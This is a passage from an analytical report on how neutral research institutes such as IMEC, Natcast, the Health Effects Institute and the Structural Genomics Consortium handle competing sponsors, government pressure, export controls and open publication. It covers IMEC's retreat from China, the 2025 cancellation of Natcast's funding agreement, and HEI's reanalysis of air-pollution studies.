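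None of these firms seems to have published a comparison of Sematech and IMEC, so their views have to be inferred from their behaviour. Intel and Texas Instruments supported Sematech for years while also working with IMEC, so they did not treat IMEC as a substitute. They probably wanted different things from each, since Sematech helped them get reliable machines for the next factory, while IMEC studied technology several generations away. Micron is the most suggestive case. It left Sematech because it wanted research on manufacturing processes, and by 2006 it was a partner in IMEC's lithography programme. But that was 14 years after it left, and it may have joined simply to get early access to EUV lithography.

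Sematech later moved its headquarters to Albany, New York. Some of its largest members left, and in 2015 SUNY Polytechnic Institute absorbed what remained.

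## When governments limit neutrality: IMEC's Chinese partners and the end of Natcast

Sematech turned away Japanese-owned firms because American taxpayers were paying half its costs. IMEC took clients from almost anywhere, including China, until the United States began to restrict what Chinese chipmakers could buy and learn. In 2025 the American government also ended its support for Natcast, a non-profit less than two years old that it had helped to create, partly in imitation of IMEC.

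### A host with no chipmaker to protect

Van den hove attributes IMEC's success to Belgium's lack of a large chipmaker. This explanation depends on what rival firms expect of governments. A government with a large chipmaker at home has a reason to steer public research towards it. Foreign firms will suspect the government of doing so even if it never does, and may withhold their best ideas.

IMEC's French counterpart, Leti, belongs to the CEA, the state's atomic and alternative energy commission. According to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Securing European Chip R&D as Chinese Competition Intensifies* (2025), the CEA has an investment arm that can weigh national priorities as well as profit. Start-ups in its strategic portfolio get privileged access to the CEA's facilities, researchers and intellectual property, including Leti's. A foreign competitor of one of those start-ups might hesitate to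 show Leti an unfinished idea. IMEC also has a start-up fund, but Van den hove told CSIS that the fund's managers work at arm's length from IMEC and that some of IMEC's client companies have invested in the fund.

Belgium became a neutral host without planning to. De Decker and Loiseau (2025), writing for the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, argue that the country specialised in research because it lacked the money and industrial scale for factories. This position attracts foreign clients, but De Decker and Loiseau consider it a weakness because those clients now influence what IMEC studies and Belgium has few companies big enough to use the results.

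IMEC tried to protect this position in 2008 by staying out of the European research scheme Eureka, because the projects often supported national champions. Core partners such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC would have had less reason to discuss their plans with an institute that helped European governments build up competitors.

### Work with Chinese firms

China was a growing market for IMEC in the mid-2010s. In 2015 IMEC worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm to help SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, set up a research company. The Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, visited Leuven in October 2018 and spoke of the "vast business opportunities" of working with China, according to a Chinese government account that The Japan Times quoted in 2021.

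Within eight months the US Commerce Department had put Huawei on its entity list, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American technology. More restrictions on Chinese chip companies followed. By the summer of 2021 IMEC had fewer than five people in China and did no research there, Van den hove told The Japan Times. He said IMEC strictly followed export rules, including Washington's. It still took part in a scholarship scheme for Chinese researchers, and local media reported that it had joined a chip industry association in the Chinese city of Wuxi that February.

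IMEC had therefore begun to pull back well before March 2024, when the news site Politico reported that it had "drastically" reduced its Chinese work. Van Gerven's *Imec is backing off from China* attributes that statement to the Flemish economy ministry, which oversees IMEC, while Techzine's *Imec forced to cut ties with China* attributes it to IMEC. Both quote IMEC as saying only that it had "refined" its policy in response to world events. Techzine adds that IMEC was completing its existing commitments to Chinese partners.

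By about 2025 IMEC's remaining collaborations with Chinese organisations involved only "non-critical" technology. Van den hove told visiting journalists, including a contributor to the Washington think tank CEPA, that IMEC was "winding them down at a very high speed". In 2026 IMEC had sites in ten countries, not including China.

IMEC's revenue rose by about a tenth in 2024 despite the loss of Chinese business. IMEC presumably gave up some future income, but it kept the clients who pay for most of its research. SMIC and Huawei were hurt more, because they could no longer do research at IMEC as companies based in China.

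### The espionage case

In 2018 the Flemish newspaper De Tijd reported that Belgian authorities had deported a Chinese researcher at IMEC on suspicion of espionage. Van den hove confirmed this to The Japan Times and said it had happened some time before the report. He added that IMEC had dealt with other people, from more than one country, who broke its code of conduct.

Later accounts differ. One CEPA article describes a single researcher who lost a residence permit about a decade earlier, while the other refers to several researchers deported in recent years. None of these accounts mentions a trial or explains what the researcher allegedly took. Belgium acted on a suspicion, and withdrawing a permit does not prove theft.

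The case still shows a limit to what IMEC can promise its clients. Its contracts determine which partners may see a result, but a government decides who may live in the country and work in the laboratory. A deportation probably reassures some clients, because it suggests the authorities are watching for spies. It may also worry foreign firms that send residents to Leuven, since they have no say in how Belgium judges their employees.

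### Why IMEC followed American rules

Van den hove called IMEC's adoption of American export controls voluntary, since European rules were looser. He told CSIS that IMEC worked mainly on the most advanced technology and that its key partners for this work were in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Rising tensions, he said, had made it impossible to work with everybody.

IMEC was legally free to keep its ties with SMIC, but doing so would have put its business with American firms at risk. Its cleanrooms use American machines, and its largest and best-known clients include Intel, Nvidia and other American firms. Van Gerven points out that many of IMEC's customers and partners had already cut back their Chinese business under American pressure. If IMEC had kept working with SMIC, those firms might have worried that their research was reaching a company they could not legally supply.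 The US government was also paying attention to IMEC, which a White House review of chip supply chains named alongside ASML in June 2021.

De Decker and Loiseau write that Belgian policymakers had no say in the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the Flemish government's statements. Before the 2024 announcement, Flemish economy minister Jo Brouns, whose ministry oversees IMEC, had said that the institute had to "focus mainly on like-minded countries". Perhaps they meant Belgium's federal government, which does not oversee IMEC. IMEC was already following Washington's rules in 2021, so Brouns was probably endorsing a change that had begun without his involvement.

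The United States influenced IMEC's choice of partners more than the governments that fund IMEC did. The US provides little of IMEC's public funding and has no seat on its board, but IMEC cannot do advanced research without American companies. According to Shivakumar's report, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), most of the world's top chip firms, except the major Chinese ones, took part in IMEC's programmes in 2024. IMEC remains neutral between Intel and Samsung because their governments are allies.

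### New sites in allied countries

As IMEC left China, it expanded in countries on good terms with the United States. In December 2022 it agreed to work with Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese chipmaker. In November 2026 it announced a research team at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, which the university calls IMEC's first research base in Japan. Evertiq's *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido* (2026) gives a target of about 15 researchers and engineers within five years. The team will study how to move data with light instead of electricity, including with optical parts packaged together with a chip. Japan's economy ministry supports the project, and IMEC expects it to help Rapidus and other firms.

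With fifteen people, the base is too small to change an institute with thousands of employees, so it probably matters more for recruitment and relations with Japan. Graduate students from Hokkaido have already begun training in Leuven.

The Government of Spain (2026) has committed 500 million euros to a research centre in Malaga, which it is financing with IMEC in collaboration with the regional government of Andalusia. IMEC International set up a Spanish foundation in March 2026, and three months later the cabinet approved 8 million euros for its first research, on flat lenses and more efficient chips. According to CEPA, the laboratory is due to open in 2029.

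Van den hove told CSIS in 2024 that IMEC had a team in California that helped start-ups design chips and get access to advanced technology. Its other American projects covered superconducting materials in Florida, very thin materials in Indiana and car electronics in Michigan. IMEC was also discussing joint work with the Albany research complex in New York. Vifflin reported for Reuters in September 2025 that IMEC was seeking closer ties with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google, which need more efficient chips for their data centres.

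Each host government wants local benefits in return. Spain hopes that its own universities and companies will use the results from Malaga, and Japan wants to revive its chip industry. These aims are compatible with IMEC's neutrality as long as the sites add research that would not otherwise happen, but they would conflict with it if a government asked IMEC to keep a promising result within its borders.

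### What European money requires

Van Gerven predicted in 2024 that governments would attach conditions to money from the European Chips Act, which helps pay for IMEC's NanoIC pilot line. An obvious condition would be priority for European firms.

The Act's general terms are less restrictive. Under its preamble, publicly funded pilot lines should be open to a wide range of users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms. Large companies should pay market prices or cost plus a reasonable margin, while small firms and universities may get lower prices or preferential access. The preamble expressly includes foreign research and commercial partners, partly because their fees help cover the costs. It therefore distinguishes users by size rather than nationality. However, a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and the grant agreement for a pilot line can add conditions.

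Some of IMEC's other European work has a narrower purpose. In April 2025 IMEC became coordinator of a group of 12 European partners developing the EU Chips Design Platform, which will help start-ups, small firms and research bodies get design tools, training and capital. TSMC and Samsung have little to gain from the platform, but it doesn't disadvantage them.

Companies also provide almost half the money for NanoIC, although De Decker and Loiseau, and CEPA, sometimes describe the whole sum as Chips Act money. If IMEC gave European users priority, it would risk losing the foreign clients it needs to keep the new cleanroom busy. Europe also has few firms that could use a pilot line for the most advanced chips. When NanoIC was announced, Van den hove said nobody should see it as a first step towards making such chips in Europe, Sterling reported for Reuters.

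Political pressure may matter more than formal terms. In *Rede*, an undated speech about the pilot line, the Prime Minister of Belgium presented such projects as a way to ensure that the rest of the world cannot build the future without Europe. Anda Bologa of CEPA went further and called IMEC a "powerful weapon" that could defend Europe against the Trump administration as well as China. If the European Union threatened to restrict access to IMEC in a trade dispute, American chipmakers would have good reason to move their research elsewhere. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, was more open at IMEC's conference in May 2025. Science|Business reported that she promised to continue Europe's tradition of cooperation while securing its supply of chips.

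IMEC's leaders now speak more openly about European industry than they did in 2008. *Imec CEO calls for stronger AI design push in EU’s Chips Act* (Sterling, 2026) quotes Vandenameele as hoping that Europe would produce "the Nvidias of the future". Nvidia is an IMEC client, but IMEC can ask for new European companies without giving them better terms, and every client already accepts that its rivals can join. Still, IMEC once stayed out of Eureka to avoid helping national champions, and it is now asking the European Union to help create some.

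### How the Commerce Department designed Natcast

The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center to do research, build prototypes, train workers and run an investment fund with private partners. The center was to be a public-private consortium, but the law did not specify who should operate it.

In April 2023 the department announced that it wanted a new, independent non-profit to do so. Officials chose a five-member selection committee, the committee chose trustees, and the trustees registered a company in Delaware on 19 October 2023. They called it SemiUS and later renamed it Natcast. Its chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, had spent more than 36 years at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software.

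Shivakumar thought IMEC held major lessons for Natcast, and some of the people involved in Natcast cited IMEC as an inspiration, according to Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. Zhang interviewed five people, all anonymous, who had sat on Natcast's board or overseen it in government. One former Commerce official told her that nearly every major chip company did its precompetitive research at IMEC, which was "wonderful, except it's not in the U.S."

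Natcast planned three research sites. The first was in the existing Albany complex, where the department and Natcast expected to spend up to $825 million initially and offer access to EUV lithography. The others were a design centre in California and a chip-packaging pilot plant in Arizona. All three were meant for work too large for a university laboratory but too early for a company's production line.

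On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department signed an agreement to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion and make it the centre's operator for ten years. The department had to pay in advance every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it could end the agreement only for specified reasons. A former member of the department's industrial advisory committee told Zhang that independence was supposed to protect long-term research from the uncertainty of annual government budgets.

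The government did not appoint Natcast's trustees, but it kept some control over what they did. The Department of Commerce could reject certain projects and reviewed annual financial plans, according to the US Department of Justice's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). A former trustee told Zhang that the Commerce Department could veto every programme, and considered this excessive. Others thought it had too little control. With its own board and fee-paying industrial members, Natcast would have been closer to a neutral institute than to a members' consortium, despite the wording of the law.

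Membership was less voluntary than at IMEC. Some companies that accepted federal subsidies for new factories, including Micron for its factories in New York, had to make reasonable efforts to take part in the centre. Natcast would set the terms of membership, including any fees. The requirement would have brought in large firms quickly, but joining would not have shown that they valued the research. IMEC's clients can decline to renew a contract without putting a factory subsidy at risk.

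Natcast's planners also hoped for more financial independence than IMEC, which still depended on government money after 40 years. The former committee member told Zhang that Natcast would eventually have to support itself without government money. In the CSIS interview, Charles Wessner said people had discussed giving the American centre about five years to do so.

### Why the government cancelled the agreement

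Natcast's work slowed as soon as the new administration took office. Zhang's sources said the department's leaders did not approve Natcast's research agenda, new grants, investment fund or plans for the three sites. By August 2025 Natcast had drawn $50 million of the $7.4 billion, less than 1 percent. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that this was partly because the department was holding up payments.

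On 25 August the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (2025), told Hanford in a letter that the agreement had never been valid and that the department would not honour it. He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets a federal agency establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically authorises it. Congress passed the act to stop departments from moving public money into companies that it could not easily supervise.

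The Justice Department had given Commerce the same advice orally five days earlier, and it published its three-step argument on 2 September.

Justice Department lawyers first looked for specific permission and found none. The 2022 law required the commerce secretary to establish a centre, not a corporation. In the same law, Congress told the energy secretary to establish a non-profit foundation, so it evidently knew how to give such an instruction.

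They next concluded that the Commerce Department had established Natcast even though private trustees signed the incorporation papers. The department had chosen the selection committee that picked the trustees. It had also paid for a 249-page guidebook of model by-laws and company policies, which the trustees followed closely. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the commerce secretary and had helped choose the selection committee before signing the articles of incorporation.

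Finally, the lawyers found that Natcast acted as an agency because it existed to carry out a task Congress had given the department, and all its initial funding was federal.

The facts about the guidebook and the selection committee make this a serious argument. However, the same Justice Department office had earlier told the Biden administration informally that the plan was lawful, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk considerable. The new opinion withdrew that advice. No court has ruled on the dispute, so the opinion is only the executive branch's view of its own contract.

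The opinion would make any similar institute hard to set up. If the department kept firm control of Natcast, it might break the 1945 law in another way, but if it gave up control, it might be handing public power to a private body, which raises a constitutional problem. The lawyers left both questions open, but added that a lack of government control can be a reason for more scrutiny. Natcast's independence, which was meant to make companies trust it, therefore weakened its legal position.

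There were safer ways to set up Natcast. Congress could have created it by name, as it did with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. Or companies could have founded it themselves and sought public money, as Sematech's members did.

Lutnick also made a political case. In a US Department of Commerce press release, he called Natcast a "slush fund" that had enriched supporters of President Biden. In his letter, he noted that most of Natcast's executives, and many of its trustees, had worked at the department or sat on its advisory committee. Manufacturing Dive noted that many of them, including Hanford, also had decades of experience in the chip industry. Both can be true, because the advisory committee drew on people from industry. The charge of enrichment is weaker, since Natcast had drawn so little of the money.

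The law was probably not the administration's only concern. Payments and approvals had stalled months before the Justice Department gave its advice, and Zhang's sources believed Lutnick wanted projects that would show results before Trump's term ended. In his letter, Lutnick also objected to the agreement itself because it limited what future administrations could do.

### What happened to the staff, sites and money

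Natcast did not fight the decision in court. Its board discussed suing but decided against it, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site and not a strong source on chip policy. Natcast published an account of its 18 months of work, hoping someone else would continue it. It did not answer IEEE Spectrum's questions before the magazine published its article. An unnamed person told CryptoRank that companies kept quiet because they feared losing federal subsidies.

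Natcast got two weeks' notice of its closure, according to Daniel Goetzel, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, whereas federal programmes usually get much longer to wind down. By late November 2025 it had laid off most of its staff and kept only a few people to finish the closure.

The government also cancelled funding for all three sites. Natcast had already paid a large team to design the Arizona plant, and one of Zhang's sources expected a penalty for leaving the California site early. Albany was in the best position because the complex had existed since 1997 and New York State had separately committed $1 billion to expand it.

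The national centre still exists in law, but the Commerce Department intends to spend the money differently. Its standards agency, NIST, invited proposals of at least $10 million each and will accept them until 30 September 2029. NIST officials compared their approach to venture capital and urged applicants to suggest how taxpayers could earn a financial return. Companies that win awards may have to pay royalties or share revenue.

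Funding separate projects could produce useful technology faster than a new institute would, but it does not give rivals a shared laboratory or a staff they all trust. Two former officials expected the department to help individual companies develop products in exchange for shares in them. The United States had already taken a stake in Intel that August, and a government that owns part of one chipmaker would find it harder to persuade the others that its research centre was neutral.

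### Why IMEC was harder to close

Natcast in 2025 depended almost entirely on public money, as IMEC did in its first years. Flanders could have closed IMEC then about as easily as Lutnick closed Natcast. The table compares Natcast with today's IMEC.

| | IMEC | Natcast |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 years in 2026 | 22 months when the government withdrew |
| Initial public money | About $72 million | Up to $7.4 billion over ten years, of which it drew $50 million |
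| Main source of income | Companies and other customers, 70% in 2025 | The US Commerce Department |
| Research facilities | Its own cleanrooms and pilot line | Three sites still being planned or set up |
| Why firms take part | They want the research | They want the research, or their factory subsidies require an effort to join |
| Length of government agreement | Five years, renewable | Ten years, cancelled after seven months |

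If Flanders stopped its grant, IMEC would lose much of its early research, but it would still have machines, staff, patents and contracts with hundreds of companies, which would complain about the cut. Natcast had few defenders because its members had not yet received much and its sites did not yet employ many people. Its planners tried instead to protect it from the government with a ten-year contract, but that contract was with the government itself.

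Natcast's size probably made matters worse. A single administration, in its last week in office, promised it a budget about 100 times Flanders' initial investment in IMEC, before adjusting for inflation. IMEC grew slowly enough for Flemish governments to judge its results before giving it more money. An American institute that started with a smaller grant might have attracted less attention, though it could not have built three major research sites.

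A replacement would first have to win back the companies. One former Commerce official told Zhang that they had spent several years helping to plan the centre, and that many might now decide not to join another attempt.

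## Two shared institutes that publish their results: the Health Effects Institute and the Structural Genomics Consortium

IMEC's partners pay for knowledge that outsiders cannot get, or get only later. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), headquartered in Toronto, also take money from competing companies, but they publish their results for everyone. HEI studies whether air pollution harms people, and its sponsors include the companies whose engines cause some of that pollution. The SGC works out the shapes of human proteins, which helps companies design drugs, and it takes out no patents.

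### Why carmakers and their regulator founded HEI

A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, required vehicle makers to test how their vehicles' emissions affected health. The companies were on poor terms with their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and both sides used research mainly to defend their positions. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) calls this "dueling, defensive science" in *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better arrangement in 1978 and 1979, and HEI opened in 1980 as an independent non-profit. Its charter, quoted in EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, requires it to give its results to the public as well as to government agencies.

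The companies had good reasons to pay. They had to do the tests anyway, and few people would have believed a carmaker that declared its own exhaust safe. They also had less to lose from sharing than chipmakers do, because a finding about exhaust usually affects the whole industry and gives no single company an advantage. Findings about one type of engine are an exception, since a study of diesel exhaust matters more to Cummins and Detroit Diesel, two of HEI's sponsors, than to a company that sells mostly petrol cars.

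HEI has traditionally received half its core funding from the EPA and half from industry. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) lists 24 car and engine makers among the sponsors. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. Other organisations pay for particular projects or programmes.

### Who chooses the studies and who judges them

Nobody affiliated with a sponsor may sit on HEI's board, according to HEI Energy's *Our mission*. The founding chair, from 1980 to 2001, was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whose dismissal President Nixon had ordered. In 2025 the board had 11 directors. The chair, Richard Meserve, was a lawyer and former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and six of the others were current or retired university professors. One of those professors also chaired the board of a large motorists' organisation,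 so the rule does not exclude people with links to motoring.

Below the board, HEI has one committee that commissions studies and another that reviews them. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards, reproduces the EPA's description of how they work. HEI writes a five-year plan after consulting its sponsors and others. The Research Committee then invites proposals, asks outside experts to assess them and selects the best. The board gives final approval after checking how the committee reached its decision. The Research Committee then oversees the studies.

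When the researchers finish, the Review Committee organises expert reviews of their report. It also writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. In 2025, the Research Committee had 11 members and the Review Committee had nine, and nobody sat on both.

A separate committee can review a study more impartially than the people who chose it and oversaw it for years, because it has no past decision to defend. The review also costs little. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $403,000 on reviewing studies and $4.8 million on the studies themselves, or about 8 cents on review for every dollar of research.

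### Testing the Harvard Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies

In its best-known project, HEI checked two studies by other scientists. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities, whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues reported on 552,138 adults in an American Cancer Society study that began in 1982. Both groups found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles, which are less than 0.0025 millimetres across. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results when it set a new national limit for fine particles.

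Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to see the original data. Some argued that data collected with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and unrestricted access would also have overridden the researchers' rights in their own work. The EPA urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to find a way to share the data. Both asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it full access.

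According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board appointed a nine-member panel in June 1997 to oversee the project. The board rejected anyone who had been involved in the two studies, but it did not automatically reject scientists who had spoken publicly about the new limit. Rejecting them would probably have excluded many of those who knew the subject best. An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and other organisations commented on the plans.

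Thirteen teams applied. The panel looked at their statistical experience and then at possible conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers, work for advocates on either side, or having helped write the EPA's scientific case for the limit. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team could use the participants' individual records, including information from a national index of deaths. It had to keep them in a secure computing facility and return or destroy them at the end. Neither the team nor HEI could pass them to anyone else without the original researchers' written consent. The original researchers kept ownership of their data and could write a response for the final report, but they did not take part in the new analysis. HEI promised to publish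 all the methods and results.

The team first audited a sample of the data. It found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded or excluded people, but correcting them did not materially change the results. It could not audit the pollution measurements in the Cancer Society study, so it built a new set from historical data and got essentially the same results. It then repeated the original calculations.

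| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Difference between the most and least polluted city, in micrograms per cubic metre | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original relative risk of death | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for differences such as smoking. The two studies covered different ranges of pollution, so their figures are not directly comparable. For the same increase of 10 micrograms, the original estimates imply a death rate about 13 percent higher in Six Cities and about 7 percent higher in the Cancer Society study. The reanalysis confirmed that each figure followed from its study's data but did not settle how large the effect was.

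### What the reanalysis changed

Krewski's team next looked for other explanations of the deaths. It added personal details that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as marital status and physical activity, and facts about each city, such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most of these made little difference.

When the team included sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, in the Cancer Society analysis, the link between fine particles and deaths became much weaker. This result could have suited the carmakers, because power stations and factories emit far more sulphur dioxide than cars do. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be causing the deaths.

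The team also accounted for neighbouring cities tending to have similar pollution and death rates, since treating such cities as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. This correction reduced the estimated effect of fine particles but did not remove it. In Six Cities, the effect also dropped substantially when the team accounted for the general fall in pollution during the study, but it remained statistically significant. In both studies, the link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

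A special panel of the Review Committee then assessed the reanalysis. It agreed that several pollutants might be responsible, but warned that the correction for neighbouring cities might have been too strong for pollutants that spread over whole regions, such as fine particles. It also said that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution causes deaths.

The EPA kept its limit on fine particles and now counts reanalysis of studies behind important policies among HEI's main goals. HEI later supported a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants, which DieselNet says extended the period to 18 years. The big carmakers continued to fund HEI even though the reanalysis had largely upheld the evidence for a rule that industry had questioned.

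Some critics did not accept the result. The Fox News column *The EPA's Secret Science* objected that the Cancer Society had relied on 70,000 volunteers who questioned their own friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had checked the answers. It called the data on exercise especially doubtful, because people who exercised heavily seemed to die at the same rate as those who did not exercise.

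HEI's audit could not fully resolve this, since auditors can check whether an answer was copied correctly but not whether it was true. Still, poor data on exercise would explain the link with pollution only if people in dirtier cities also exercised less. The column's objection is therefore more a reason to doubt the exact size of the effect than to doubt that it exists.

### Does industry money influence HEI?

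Companies that could lose from HEI's findings provide much of its money, so people have long asked whether it is biased. When the institute was six years old, Congress had GAO examine its structure, internal controls and scientific credibility. An interviewer raised the question again in India Environment Portal's *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*. HEI's representative replied that independent scientists made up the board, and that HEI tried to talk to all sides and did not recommend policies.

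Staying out of policy helps HEI keep sponsors who disagree with one another, but it would not stop them from influencing the research. HEI's published findings are better evidence of independence, because they include results unfavorable to the carmakers that help pay for its studies. In 2010 an HEI review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes asthma worse in children. In 2025 HEI published a study by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues, who found that national limits on exhaust had probably improved the health of newborns, while local measures against congestion seemed to have had little effect.

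Influence over which questions HEI studies is harder to rule out. Sponsors help identify the research needs in its five-year plan. Although no company can rewrite a finding, the companies together might steer the plan away from a subject they feared. The EPA also helps shape the plan and can press for that subject, but only if its leaders want the answer and keep contributing enough money to have a say.

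### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's contribution to HEI's main air pollution programme fell by almost half in the year to June 2025, while industry's stayed the same.

| Income, in millions of dollars | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |
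| Total | 13.0 | 13.3 |

A large increase in EPA money for energy research, mainly on oil and gas, made up for the loss. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

Part of the fall in the main grant is probably due to the gap between the previous grant, which ended in March 2025, and its replacement, which began in September. The replacement is also smaller, at $15 million until August 2030. HEI received $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and the same amount for the next five years.

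That comes to $3 million a year. If industry continues to give about $5.3 million, it will provide nearly two-thirds of the two sides' total. Its share of the main programme's funding may be lower, since some industry money may go to other research. Even so, HEI will find it harder to answer critics by pointing to an equal split.

The EPA's Office of Research and Development ran the 2015 grant, but the EPA later decided to close that office, a decision that "appalled" a Senate committee, according to E&E News' *Senate spending bills take Trump to task*. The new grant comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the air pollution rules and so has a more direct interest in HEI's findings. The grant's stated goals include clean air and protecting jobs in the American car industry.

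HEI could have lost more, because the Trump administration had proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 55 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. Congress refused and gave the agency $8.82 billion for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations*, 2026). In November 2026 HEI was still inviting scientists to apply for research funding. Natcast closed within months of losing its federal support, but HEI has a second group of sponsors, who have funded it for more than 40 years.

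### Why drug companies wanted research without patents

The SGC's sponsors had a different reason to want open results. Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Aspirin, for example, blocks a protein that produces signals for swelling and pain. A chemist who knows a protein's shape can design molecules to fit it. This can bring a new medicine forward by 18 months or more, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, but working out each shape is expensive.

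Edwards (2023), the SGC's head, traces the idea to 1999, when the Human Genome Project was revealing thousands of new proteins. University scientists tended to avoid human proteins because bacterial ones were simpler to work with, while biotechnology firms and some universities were patenting the shapes of human proteins. Drug companies feared a "patent thicket", in which a firm needs permission from many patent owners before starting work on a drug. GSK, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and the British medical charity Wellcome proposed a shared body that would publish the shapes instead.

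Once a protein's shape is public, nobody can patent it. A company that pays for open research therefore gives up owning the result, but makes sure that no rival will own it either. IMEC also guards against companies using patents to block their rivals, but it does so by collecting the rights itself and licensing them to its partners.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) started in 2003 as a British-registered charity with two main laboratories. It now supports about 250 scientists in six university laboratories in Canada, the United States and Europe (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2024). Thirteen drug companies have helped fund it over the years, along with governments and charities.

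### Confidential requests and open answers

Funders nominate proteins for the SGC to study. A nomination could reveal which disease a company is working on, so the SGC keeps the list of targets confidential. It then publishes its findings, which anyone may use.

Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, call this "mediated revealing". Suppose a company is secretly looking for a drug against a kidney disease and needs the shape of one protein. If it asks a university openly, its rivals could learn of its plans. If it asks the SGC, the protein goes onto a list with those that other funders want. When the SGC publishes the shape, the rivals can use it too, but they do not learn who asked for it or why.

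The SGC's funders keep only their questions private, while suppliers at IMEC could keep test results private. As at IMEC, the funders have to trust the staff.

The protection is imperfect because a rival can see which proteins the SGC has published and may guess which company was interested in them, especially if few companies work on the disease. Perkmann and Schildt conclude only that the arrangement minimises the competitive harm. They studied one organisation, and firms that found the risk too great would have been less likely to join it.

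The arrangement also has to attract scientists, who may not want to spend years answering companies' questions. Perkmann and Schildt found that the SGC made industry's research topics more attractive to scientists by letting them also pursue their own goals. Open publication presumably helps, because academic careers depend on publishing. SGC scientists contribute to about 125 papers a year, about 25 of them with co-authors from industry.

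### Why companies pay for what their rivals get free

A drug company could let others pay for the SGC and still use every protein structure it publishes, but it would have no say in which proteins come first. The SGC cannot study everything at once, so a company that nominates nothing may wait years for the structure it needs, or never get it. Funders may also learn from working with SGC scientists, as the joint papers suggest, and some of that knowledge will not be published.

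Sharing also lowers the cost to each funder. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023) links more than $400 million of early research projects to the SGC over 20 years, an average of about $20 million a year divided among all the funders.

Finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine. Companies can use the same shape to design different molecules, patent them and compete over which works best. In *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, Lee (2015) argues that this kind of open research makes the early stages of drug discovery faster and less risky. Lee worked for the SGC, but the companies have funded it continuously for about two decades, which supports the argument.

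The SGC later moved beyond protein shapes to make chemical probes, which are molecules that researchers use to switch off a particular protein and see what happens. SGC slides link several openly released probes to experimental drugs that companies including GSK, Janssen and CellCentric tested in patients, mostly against cancer. This shows that openness did not stop companies from developing their own drugs. It is weaker evidence that the probes made those drugs possible, because some companies may already have been working on the same proteins.

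RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* found the open model viable and attractive to investors. The SGC commissioned the evaluation, which is a reason for some caution.

### Neutral institutes or consortia?

The five questions that separate a neutral institute from a members' consortium clearly classify HEI, but the answers for the SGC are mixed.

| | HEI | SGC |
|---|---|---|
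| Who governs? | A board with nobody from the sponsors | The charity's own managers run the research, but funders help choose the proteins |
| Who pays? | The EPA and vehicle and engine makers, with others for some programmes | Drug companies, charities and governments |
| Who owns the scarce equipment or knowledge? | Mostly the researchers and universities that do the studies | Universities house the laboratories, and the SGC patents nothing |
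| Who may use the results? | Everyone | Everyone |
| Who may publish them? | HEI and the researchers it funds | The scientists who do the work |

HEI is a neutral institute because its sponsors advise it but do not govern it. The SGC is called a consortium, and companies helped found it and still influence its programme, but it has its own research organisation, with scientists in universities. In 2010 the SGC advised others planning such partnerships to find the right leader before starting and not to run projects "by committee" or consensus, which was largely the opposite of what Sematech had done.

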